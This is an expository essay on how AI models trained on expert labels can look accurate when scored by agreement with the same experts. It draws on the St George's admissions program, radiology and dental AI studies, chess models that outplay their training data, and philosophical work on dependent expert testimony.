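# Circularity when AI trained on expert decisions is validated by expert agreement

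## How experts' decisions come to train a model and then to test it

Many AI systems learn a task from records of how skilled people have done it. Doctors mark scans for disease, admissions staff sort applications, or raters pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a model to those judgements. The developers then usually report how often the model agrees with the same people, or with others like them, as its accuracy. This works as long as the people were right. If they made systematic errors, the same errors can appear in both the training data and the test, and the test will then count the model's copies of them as correct.

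### The admissions program at St George's

An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications, a slow job in which staff rejected about three-quarters of candidates on their written forms alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and the other assessors chose candidates, wrote the program to mimic them, and in 1979 had the program and the assessors grade the same applicants. They agreed 90 to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was screening every application.

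At the end of 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes seeing the bias himself when he had an operator change the sex and ethnicity entered for a single applicant. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then gave women and applicants with non-European names a worse score, whatever their academic record. The commission's report, published in February 1988, found the school guilty of discrimination, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard 1988). *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson 1988), an editorial in the *British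 Medical Journal*, estimated that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Franglen had kept modifying the program until its agreement with the panel reached 90 to 95%, so, as Lowry and Macpherson put it, the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. An otherwise identical version that ignored names, birthplaces and sex would have scored lower. If the panel had been turning away about 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year on those grounds, the second version would have disagreed with the panel about those 60, and its score would have fallen by about three percentage points. The drop could have been up to six points if the school had a fixed number of interview places, because each applicant let in would have pushed another out. The fairer program would have looked worse, and anyone tuning it for a higher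 score would have had a reason to put the bias back.

Inspecting the program did not help much. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong. When some staff later questioned the weight it gave to names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules would make only a marginal difference and came from data on previous admissions, although those past decisions were the source of the problem.

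### Labels, fitting and held-out cases

Franglen tuned his program by hand. Developers now leave most of the tuning to an automatic procedure, but they still rely on experts' decisions. An expert label is an expert's answer for a case, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray or "good candidate" for a job application, recorded to train or test a model. The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. For each training case, the procedure compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatch. After many passes through the data, the model imitates the experts by reproducing most of their labels.

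This procedure never involves checking the patient's tissue or the applicant's later career. Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the consequence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*: "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." Their example was an employer who had consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model fitted to that employer's records may pick up the pattern without anyone writing it down as a rule, which makes the pattern harder to find than the weights in Franglen's program.

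The field usually calls such labels "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes how developers use them both to train a model and to measure its accuracy. Developers normally set some of the labelled cases aside before training and score the model only on those, which is called a held-out test. They do this because a model with enough adjustable numbers can store the answers to its training cases. It would then score 100% on those cases and do no better than guessing on new ones. A held-out test detects this kind of memorising very well.

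Testing on held-out cases cannot catch mistakes in the labelling, because developers divide the cases after the experts have labelled them. If the radiologists who labelled a set of scans tended to overlook small lesions, they did so in both the training and the held-out cases. A model that has learned to leave small lesions unmarked will match those labels in the test, which raises its score. Splitting the cases at random, the usual precaution, makes the two portions as alike as possible, including in how they were labelled. Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on tainted examples would seem to perform well under standard evaluation methods.

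In dentistry, expert labels can miss much of the disease before anyone divides the data into training and test sets. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists commonly look for it on a small X-ray of the tooth. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, cite work on human cadaver jaws in which readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination. That figure comes from one series of 67 teeth, so it is imprecise. A model trained on such readings learns from labels that miss much of the disease, and a held-out test based on such readings misses much of it too. Of the 44 studies of AI for this condition that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 34 used either a human reading of the same image the model saw or a label whose origin they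 could not establish.

### What the scores measure

A reference standard is whatever a study treats as the correct answer when it scores a model. It may be a biopsy, a death certificate or one radiologist's opinion, and the score is calculated the same way in each case. The table below sorts 1,000 invented scans by what the model marked and what the reference standard recorded.

| | Reference standard: condition present | Reference standard: condition absent |
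|---|---|---|
| **Model marks it present** | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| **Model marks it absent** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model marks as having it, here 90 of 100 (90%). Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model marks as free of it, here 855 of 900 (95%). The model and the reference standard match on 945 of the 1,000 scans.

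If the columns record an expert's answers, that last figure, 94.5%, is agreement (also called concordance), the share of cases on which the model and the expert give the same answer. It is accuracy only if the columns record whether the patient had the disease, regardless of what any expert said. The meaning of sensitivity and specificity also depends on what the columns record, but papers use the same names in both cases.

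The difference can be large. Suppose the columns come from a radiologist who was right about every scan except 50, in which both the radiologist and the model missed a real lesion. The table counts those 50 scans as true negatives, in the bottom right cell. In fact 150 patients had the condition and the model found 90 of them, so its sensitivity is 60% and its accuracy is 89.5%, but the table would still show 90% and 94.5%. There was a similar gap for one commercial dental platform, which according to Alkhattab and Bokhary had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images and 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan read blind. They offer these figures as an illustration, and the figures concern a family of products, so we should not assume the gap is the same size for other systems.

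Testing an AI against an expert's reading of the same material is an accepted method. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a systematic review of AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), counts a clinician's reading of the electrocardiogram as a valid reference standard. Its other valid standards include heart imaging and invasive angiography, which provide information that the electrocardiogram does not.

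Researchers often correct agreement rates for chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most possible above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At St George's about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and two graders who each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. If the 1979 figure is the share of matching yes-or-no decisions, as IEEE Spectrum reports, then 90 to 95% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.73 to 0.87. This range is only indicative, because Lowry and Macpherson call the same figure a correlation, which is a different quantity. It is still a strong result, but kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so it still counts the cases where the program and the panel marked down the same women because of a shared bias.

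### Where the circle lies

A model's agreement with experts on held-out cases is taken as evidence that the model is right. It supports that conclusion only if the experts were right on those cases, and the test does not check whether they were.

The test is informative because the model could have failed it, and a pass shows that the model can reproduce the experts' decisions on new cases. The reasoning becomes circular when someone cites the pass as evidence about who has the disease or which applicants have merit. The experts' good overall record doesn't solve this problem, because a radiologist who is right about 95% of all scans may be wrong about most of the small lesions, and those may be the cases where a hospital wants help.

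In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe 11 months of observing a large American radiology department as its managers, who were radiologists themselves, assessed five AI tools with high published scores. The managers first asked how well qualified the labellers were. For a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, the labellers were four radiologists with between four and 28 years of experience. All five tools then disappointed in the department's own trials, and the managers started to ask how anyone knew that the labels were correct. "The standard we use is the radiologists' read," one of them said, "but is the radiologist right? We don't know!" The worry was reasonable, since Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that finds diagnostic errors in 10 to 20% of cases.

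The circle can be drawn more or less tightly, and it helps to separate three degrees.

**The same experts label the training data and the test data.** This happened at St George's, where one of the experts also wrote the program. It also happens in much current work on AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other systems. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) set out to build judges that reproduce expert labels, starting with AI answers about the news. Experienced raters apply a fixed set of written standards, and their labels are used to tune the judge until agreement stops improving or the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. On a held-out test set, two experts rating whether answers were politically neutral reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to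 kappa. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. The judge therefore reproduces the experts' labels fairly well. But if the raters share a blind spot about neutrality, tuning the judge to match them more closely will reproduce that blind spot more faithfully and raise its F1.

**Different experts, with the same training and information, label the test data.** This is partly an outside check. Two people seldom make the same careless mistake, so a new reader will expose some of the first reader's random errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which two specialists, each reading 1,717 dental X-rays blind, disagreed about 22% of the teeth. But neither reader can see a lesion that does not show on the X-ray, so both will make the same error.

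The radiology department's own trials were of this kind. One tool estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Its developers had used the average of three paediatric radiologists' readings, and the hospital used the average of two of its own radiologists' readings. When the tool and the hospital disagreed, the managers wondered whether the two groups had learned different standards, but they had no outside measure of bone age to settle the question. For a mammography tool, the hospital used a weaker standard than the developers, who had trained and validated it on biopsy results. The hospital scored it mostly against one radiologist's judgement.

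**The model's own output enters the reference standard** when people label test cases by reviewing the model's suggestions, often to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 paid annotators, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags proposed by a language model, shown as a list, a list attributed to AI, or highlighted buttons. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they made most groups feel more confident, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of tags. The models scored significantly higher against the assisted labels than against the unaided ones, although the models' answers were the same. Annotators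 with suggestions failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as those without, so inattention is unlikely to explain the effect. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were not specialists, so experts on a clearer task might be less influenced by the suggestions.

Validation can also become circular after a system goes into use. From 1982 the St George's program made every first-round decision. If someone had refitted it a few years later to the school's recent admissions, it would have been trained largely on its own earlier decisions, and a new agreement score would have measured how well it matched them.

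The obvious precaution is to hide the model's answers from whoever labels the test cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends this, along with hiding the result the researcher hopes for. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) accepts that annotators who can't see the AI's scores aren't swayed by them, but points out that they also have no support and tend to revise their criteria as they go. It proposes that experts write down which pieces of information matter and that the AI only check whether an answer contains them. This keeps the model from choosing the criteria, but if an expert leaves out something important, none of the scores will account for it.

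## Which expert mistakes a model copies and which it averages out

Psychologists had evidence as early as 1961 that a model trained on experts' answers can be better than the experts. Whether it is depends on why the experts get things wrong, and recent work on chess has shown fairly precisely when such a model can do better.

A random error is a mistake that varies from expert to expert or day to day, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a fracture they would have caught on another day. Experts make a shared error when they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would explain, for example because their whole profession has learned to treat a certain faint shadow as harmless when it isn't. Other mistakes come from a lack of information, such as missing dental lesions that don't show on an X-ray. Experts also sometimes know more than their labels suggest, because a one-word answer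 leaves out the earlier scans, the patient's history and the expert's doubts.

Training on many labels tends to remove random errors but preserves errors that experts share. It cannot restore information or skill missing from the labels.

### Five experts and a vote

Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question about each case, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then wrong only if at least three experts are wrong on the same case. All five are right 32.8% of the time, exactly four 41.0% and exactly three 20.5%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time.

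If all five experts are wrong on the same 10% of cases but each is still right 80% of the time overall, each is right on 88.9% of the remaining cases. The vote is right on 98.8% of those remaining cases and none of the others, or about 89% of all cases.

| | Independent errors | Same 10% always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between any two experts | 68% | 82% |
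| Accuracy of a vote of five | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a vote of very many such experts | close to 100% | close to 90% |

The experts who share a blind spot agree with one another more often, but their vote is less accurate. Anyone who judged label quality by consistency would pick the wrong group.

Studies often use a vote like this as their reference standard. A model that got every case right would then score only 89%, because it would disagree with the second group's vote wherever the vote was wrong, while a model that copied the vote exactly would score 100% even though its true accuracy was 89%.

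Random errors can cancel without experts voting on each case. If 80% of the labels on a certain kind of scan are "fracture", a model trained on them will estimate the chance of that label at about 80%. If the developer has the model give its most likely answer, it will answer "fracture" every time, as a majority vote would. This works even with one expert who makes occasional mistakes across many similar cases, provided there are enough labels and the model treats the cases as similar. Where experts share a blind spot, all the labels are wrong in the same way, so the model will be confident in the wrong answer.

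### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out the conditions for this and tried them on chess. "Transcendence" is their term for when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. The reward can be any score for an answer, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

In their setting, a randomly chosen expert labels each case, and the model has unlimited data. The usual training procedure then leaves the model with the average of the experts' probabilities. If expert *i* gives answer *y* to case *x* with probability fᵢ(y|x), and there are *k* experts, the model learns

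f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

A pure imitator draws its answers at random, giving each one as often as the experts do, so it makes each mistake at the same rate they do. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. With one expert who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, the imitator is right 74% of the time.

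The solution is to stop drawing answers at random. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they give an answer other than the likeliest one. At 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the likeliest answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model at very low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the likeliest answer would. They also proved that this happens with a single expert who is right except for uniformly random slips, and with a group of specialists who are each right in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. In both cases, the errors are spread across the wrong answers, so the right answer is the likeliest.

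The experiment used fairly small networks, with 50 million adjustable numbers, trained on games from lichess.org. Each network was trained only on games between players rated no higher than a set ceiling. It learned to continue the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules, and then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data.

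The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is what we would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They support this with their finding that players' choices in common positions became less varied as the rating ceiling rose. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on only three models. They could also measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. If players rated around 1500 share weaknesses, that would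 also stop the third model from playing better than the players it learned from.

"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" notes that averaging out errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Programs that far surpass human play, such as AlphaGo Zero, learned from the results of games instead of from people's moves. The paper's chess models were also rated on games won and lost. Counting how often a model matched the moves of players rated below 1000 could not have shown that it played like someone rated 1500.

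Real experts' errors are rarely independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of errors that are not independent. They made up facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write short passages about them, and trained language models on the passages.

In the first experiment, the experts made independent errors. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could do so because the 20 or so experts who knew a fact gave the same answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. But with a yes-or-no label, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so if experts were each right 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong almost every time.

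When people who don't know a subject share misconceptions about it, voting can fail. A model can still beat every individual expert if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, because correct statements then outnumber the misconceptions. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. In medical labelling projects, experts may not keep to their own subjects. If a project hands out scans at random, a generalist labels as many rare tumours as a specialist does.

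Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer because they required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a model can sometimes go beyond what any of its sources knew. But the sources had both component facts right, and these experiments don't show a model correcting a mistake that every source makes.

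### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists had found much the same effect decades earlier with very simple models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists assessed 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists tried to work out which. They saw only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

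For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Then he compared the psychologists and their formulas with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas averaged 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, and 86% of the formulas correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologist they copied. The figure was the same when he fitted the formulas on half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

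An equation from this line of research, the lens model equation, shows where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's correlation with the truth, *r*, into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the true diagnosis. G is the correlation between that best formula's predictions and those of the formula fitted to the judge, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows those weights. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it reflects any skill that a weighted sum can't express. The formula fitted to the judge follows its own weights perfectly, so its correlation with the true diagnosis is G × Rₑ.

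For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and their product is the formula's 0.31. Multiplying by the psychologist's consistency of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the subtler skill adds back about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. The formula therefore gained more from being consistent than it lost by ignoring that skill.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula, and fitting a formula to it lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, raising Rₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, but G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. Weights fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46 with the same 11 scores, so a good part of the remaining gap came from weights the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach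 and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will also weight it badly.

Many researchers thought these formulas succeeded because they separated an expert's sound policy from erratic behaviour. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this idea by discarding the expert's weights. He and Corrigan kept only the direction of each measure, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five data sets, and also tried giving every measure the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the criterion, the outcome or later assessment that the judges were trying to predict.

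| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the criterion, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
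| Values of shapes in a laboratory exercise | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights overall, and equal weights did better every time. The experts seem to have contributed little to the formulas beyond which measures to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. A model can therefore outperform the experts it was trained on without learning anything subtle from them.

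The Oregon ratings come from a study of graduate admissions that Dawes first published in 1971. Faculty members rated 111 psychology students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, and Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's original scores. The committee's correlation of 0.19 is imprecise because only 23 of the students had comparable committee scores.

One exception is a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg later rescaled the financial figures, 72% of the formulas beat their officers, so the result depended on how the researcher prepared the data.

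The overall pattern has held up in larger collections of studies. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements (the version published in 2008 counts 249 settings). The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, and that of the formulas fitted to them was 0.64. Many of these were laboratory tasks. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only 35 studies of more lifelike decisions, and again the formulas did better on the whole. It found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. The judges did better on some tasks, such as estimating IQ from inkblot tests, where they beat their formulas by 0.14 to 0.19.

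The researchers found all these gains because they could compare the judges with a criterion other than the judges' own ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded any study without such a criterion. If Goldberg had scored his formulas by their agreement with the psychologists, the typical formula would have scored 0.77, and its improvements would have counted as errors along with its real mistakes.

The criteria varied in how much they depended on human judgement. A bankruptcy does not depend on anyone's opinion of the firm. Goldberg's diagnoses were clinical judgements, though according to Dawes they drew on more extensive information than the 11 scores. The criterion in the Oregon study was faculty opinion, which Kaufmann and Wittmann classify as subjective. If the faculty and the admissions committee had the same prejudice about certain students, the committee's prejudice would have been counted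 as accurate prediction. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the formulas' advantage was larger in studies with objective criteria than in those with subjective ones.

### Skill and information that never reach the label

Averaging can only use what experts record, and experts sometimes notice more than they record. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each slide and then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relationship with how long the patients lived, but the features did predict it once Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to the survival times.

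The doctors had seen things on the slides that mattered, but most of that information was lost when they combined it into one overall rating. Formulas fitted to these ratings did not recover it. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the formulas as no better than the doctors, with a difference of −0.01. An AI system trained on the overall ratings could have agreed very closely with the doctors and still been useless for estimating survival.

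The radiology department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed had a similar problem with its five AI tools. The developers of four of the tools reported AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.989 for the bone-age tool, 0.93 for the mammography tool, 0.88 for a breast ultrasound tool and between 0.85 and 0.97 for the 14 categories of the chest X-ray tool. The fifth tool outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, and it scored between 0.79 and 0.91 for matching experts' outlines. In the hospital's trial, one of its outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

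To find reasons, the managers compared what had gone into the tools with what radiologists do at work. The radiologists who read mammograms for the developers had looked only at the current images, so that people and machine would compete on equal terms. In practice, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. One manager said the developers' arrangement was "not even close to real practice". The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no clinical information about the patient. Developers had trained the brain-tumour tool on clean, research-grade scans.

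Lebovitz and colleagues describe the missing part as know-how, the practices experts use to become reasonably sure of an answer, rather than the answer itself. More labels would not supply it. If all the labellers work without earlier images, their labels lack what those images would have shown, and taking a vote does not add it. Conversely, if the labellers know the patient's history but the tool is given only the scan, the tool cannot reproduce the part of their judgement that came from the history.

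The labels were probably not the whole problem, because the two breast tools also disappointed, even though their developers had used biopsies or follow-up after a year. The hospital's trials cannot show how much of the disappointment was due to the tools, because the trials relied largely on the hospital's own radiologists. Lebovitz and colleagues were studying how managers reach decisions and did not try to separate the possible causes.

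The managers kept three of the five tools under consideration. Bone age and tumour size have no single agreed method of measurement, and one manager thought almost anything would improve on the department's way of measuring tumours. The chest tool would only decide which X-rays radiologists read first, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. They were less sure about the two breast tools, which were meant to help with the diagnosis itself. In the mammography trial, the model and the radiologist were each wrong in many cases, and the managers had no satisfactory way to weigh the model's errors against the radiologist's.

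## Why agreement with its teachers is weak evidence that a model is right

The managers who could not weigh a tool's mistakes against a radiologist's would not have got much further by running more cases of the same kind. A short argument shows why a model's agreement with the experts who taught it does little to settle whether it is right:

1. Developers fitted the model to give the experts' answers.
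2. The model will therefore tend to give the experts' answer to a case whether or not that answer is true.
3. An observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either of them.
4. So the model's agreement with the experts gives no reason to think that it tracks the truth rather than the experts.

A model tracks the truth if its answers depend on the facts of the case, such as whether a patient has a tumour, and it tracks the experts if its answers depend on what they would say, even when the experts are wrong.

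Developers train these models to give the experts' answers, but training can fail. High agreement in a held-out test is good evidence that training worked and that the model learned something that carries over to new cases, but the experts' habits carry over just as the facts do.

Under a standard rule of probability theory, an observation that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't favor either one. For example, if two infections cause fever equally often, a patient's fever won't help a doctor choose between them.

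A truthful model and a perfect imitator of the experts would not score quite the same on an agreement test. They give the same answers wherever the experts are right, but where the experts are wrong, the test counts the true answer as an error. The truthful model therefore scores lower, as it did against the vote of five experts with a shared blind spot. A score close to 100% is thus some evidence that the model is an imitator, and the argument's conclusion, if anything, overstates the value of the test.

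None of this shows that the model is wrong. Goldberg's formulas, after all, were better than the psychologists they copied.

### The guru and his followers

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem that doesn't involve machines. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who must choose between two rival experts without being able to judge their arguments. The layperson could count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them.

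Goldman derived this from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose an expert X affirms a claim H, and then a second expert Y affirms it too. The strength of their joint support is the number of times likelier it is when H is true than when H is false, which is the product of two ratios:

[P(X affirms H | H true) ÷ P(X affirms H | H false)] × [P(Y affirms H | X affirms it, H true) ÷ P(Y affirms H | X affirms it, H false)]

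The left-hand ratio is X's contribution and the right-hand ratio is Y's. When X affirms H, a follower who always copies X will affirm it with probability 1 whether H is true or false, so the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds support only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right.

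Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the expert affirms the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 0.80. The table shows how that probability changes when a second source also affirms the claim. The near-copy in the table repeats the first expert's judgment nine times in ten, and otherwise judges the claim independently and as accurately as the expert.

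| Second source | Chance of affirming, if the claim is true | Chance of affirming, if the claim is false | Ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Copies nine times in ten | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Equally good independent expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.94 |

If each of these near-copies used its own judgement in a different tenth of cases, 22 of them would have to affirm the claim to support it as much as one independent expert would.

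When the near-copy rejects a claim that the expert has affirmed, however, it must have been using its own judgement. The chance of such a rejection is 2% if the claim is true and 8% if it is false, so the odds that the claim is true fall from four to one back to even. An independent expert's dissent would have had exactly the same effect. Nearly all the information from a model that mostly copies is therefore in its disagreements with its teachers, each of which lowers its agreement score.

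A model's agreement with its teachers is evidence that it is right only if its departures from them are real judgements. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. He copies his classmate Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right about 72% of the time, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's, whether or not it matches. A model that agrees with its teachers on 83% of cases could be departing from them at random, as Chad does, or it could be correcting them in the other 17%, and its agreement score would be the same.

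Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or they may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for flaws the first person had not considered, and found that the reasons held up. Fitting a model to an expert's labels does neither, because the labels contain no reasons to examine and the procedure counts every mismatch as the model's error.

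### A copy that has not seen the answer

Someone might object that a model, unlike a follower, cannot be copying the radiologist when it analyzes a new scan, because it has no access to the radiologist's opinion of that scan.

A case in Barnett's article fits this situation better than the guru does. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, uses its head movements instead. Each method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody misapplies either. If Dawn thinks a certain chicken is female and the millions think it is male, each side is equally likely to be right. The millions count as one opinion, even if they never met and each discovered the method alone, because anyone who knew one person's answer could have predicted the rest.

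Barnett proposes, as a general test, that one opinion depends completely on another if, before hearing either, it would be rational to be certain of the first given the second. Dependence is therefore a matter of whether the agreement was predictable, and contact between the people is only one thing that can make it so. A model that imitates its teachers also passes on their method, because it applies to a new scan the weights it learned from their past answers. Its developer therefore expects it to match them before comparing their answers.

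However, real experts sometimes misapply their methods, and a model's agreement is some evidence that an expert has not done so. Suppose a profession's way of reading a scan gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a radiologist who uses it slips in one case in ten and writes down the opposite answer. The radiologist is then right 82% of the time. A model that applies the same method without slips will agree with the radiologist only when the radiologist has not slipped, so its agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 82% to 90%. Agreement from a second and third model of the same kind would leave the probability at 90%, because all of them would share the method's own mistakes.

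The same reasoning applies to models that have become more accurate than their teachers by averaging their answers. Barnett imagines a student who asks three reliable friends, who have worked separately, and adopts the majority answer. She may well be the most accurate of the four, but her opinion gives no extra evidence to someone who already knows what the three friends think. Likewise, a model can be more accurate than any expert on the panel that taught it, but its agreement with the panel's vote adds no evidence that the vote is right.

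### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle "is not in general true", and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady objects that followers may know something about whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Brazilian survey of the debate, describe Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe whatever the forecaster predicts, their belief is a reason to trust the prediction. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

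The effect can be sizeable. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, affirming 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, or to be guessing. If the odds of rain start out even, a forecast of rain raises its probability to 0.65. You then learn that a neighbour who has not looked at the sky has adopted the forecast. This neighbour follows good forecasters 90% of the time and guessers 30% of the time, so the probability that the forecaster is good rises to 75%, and the probability of rain rises to about 0.73.

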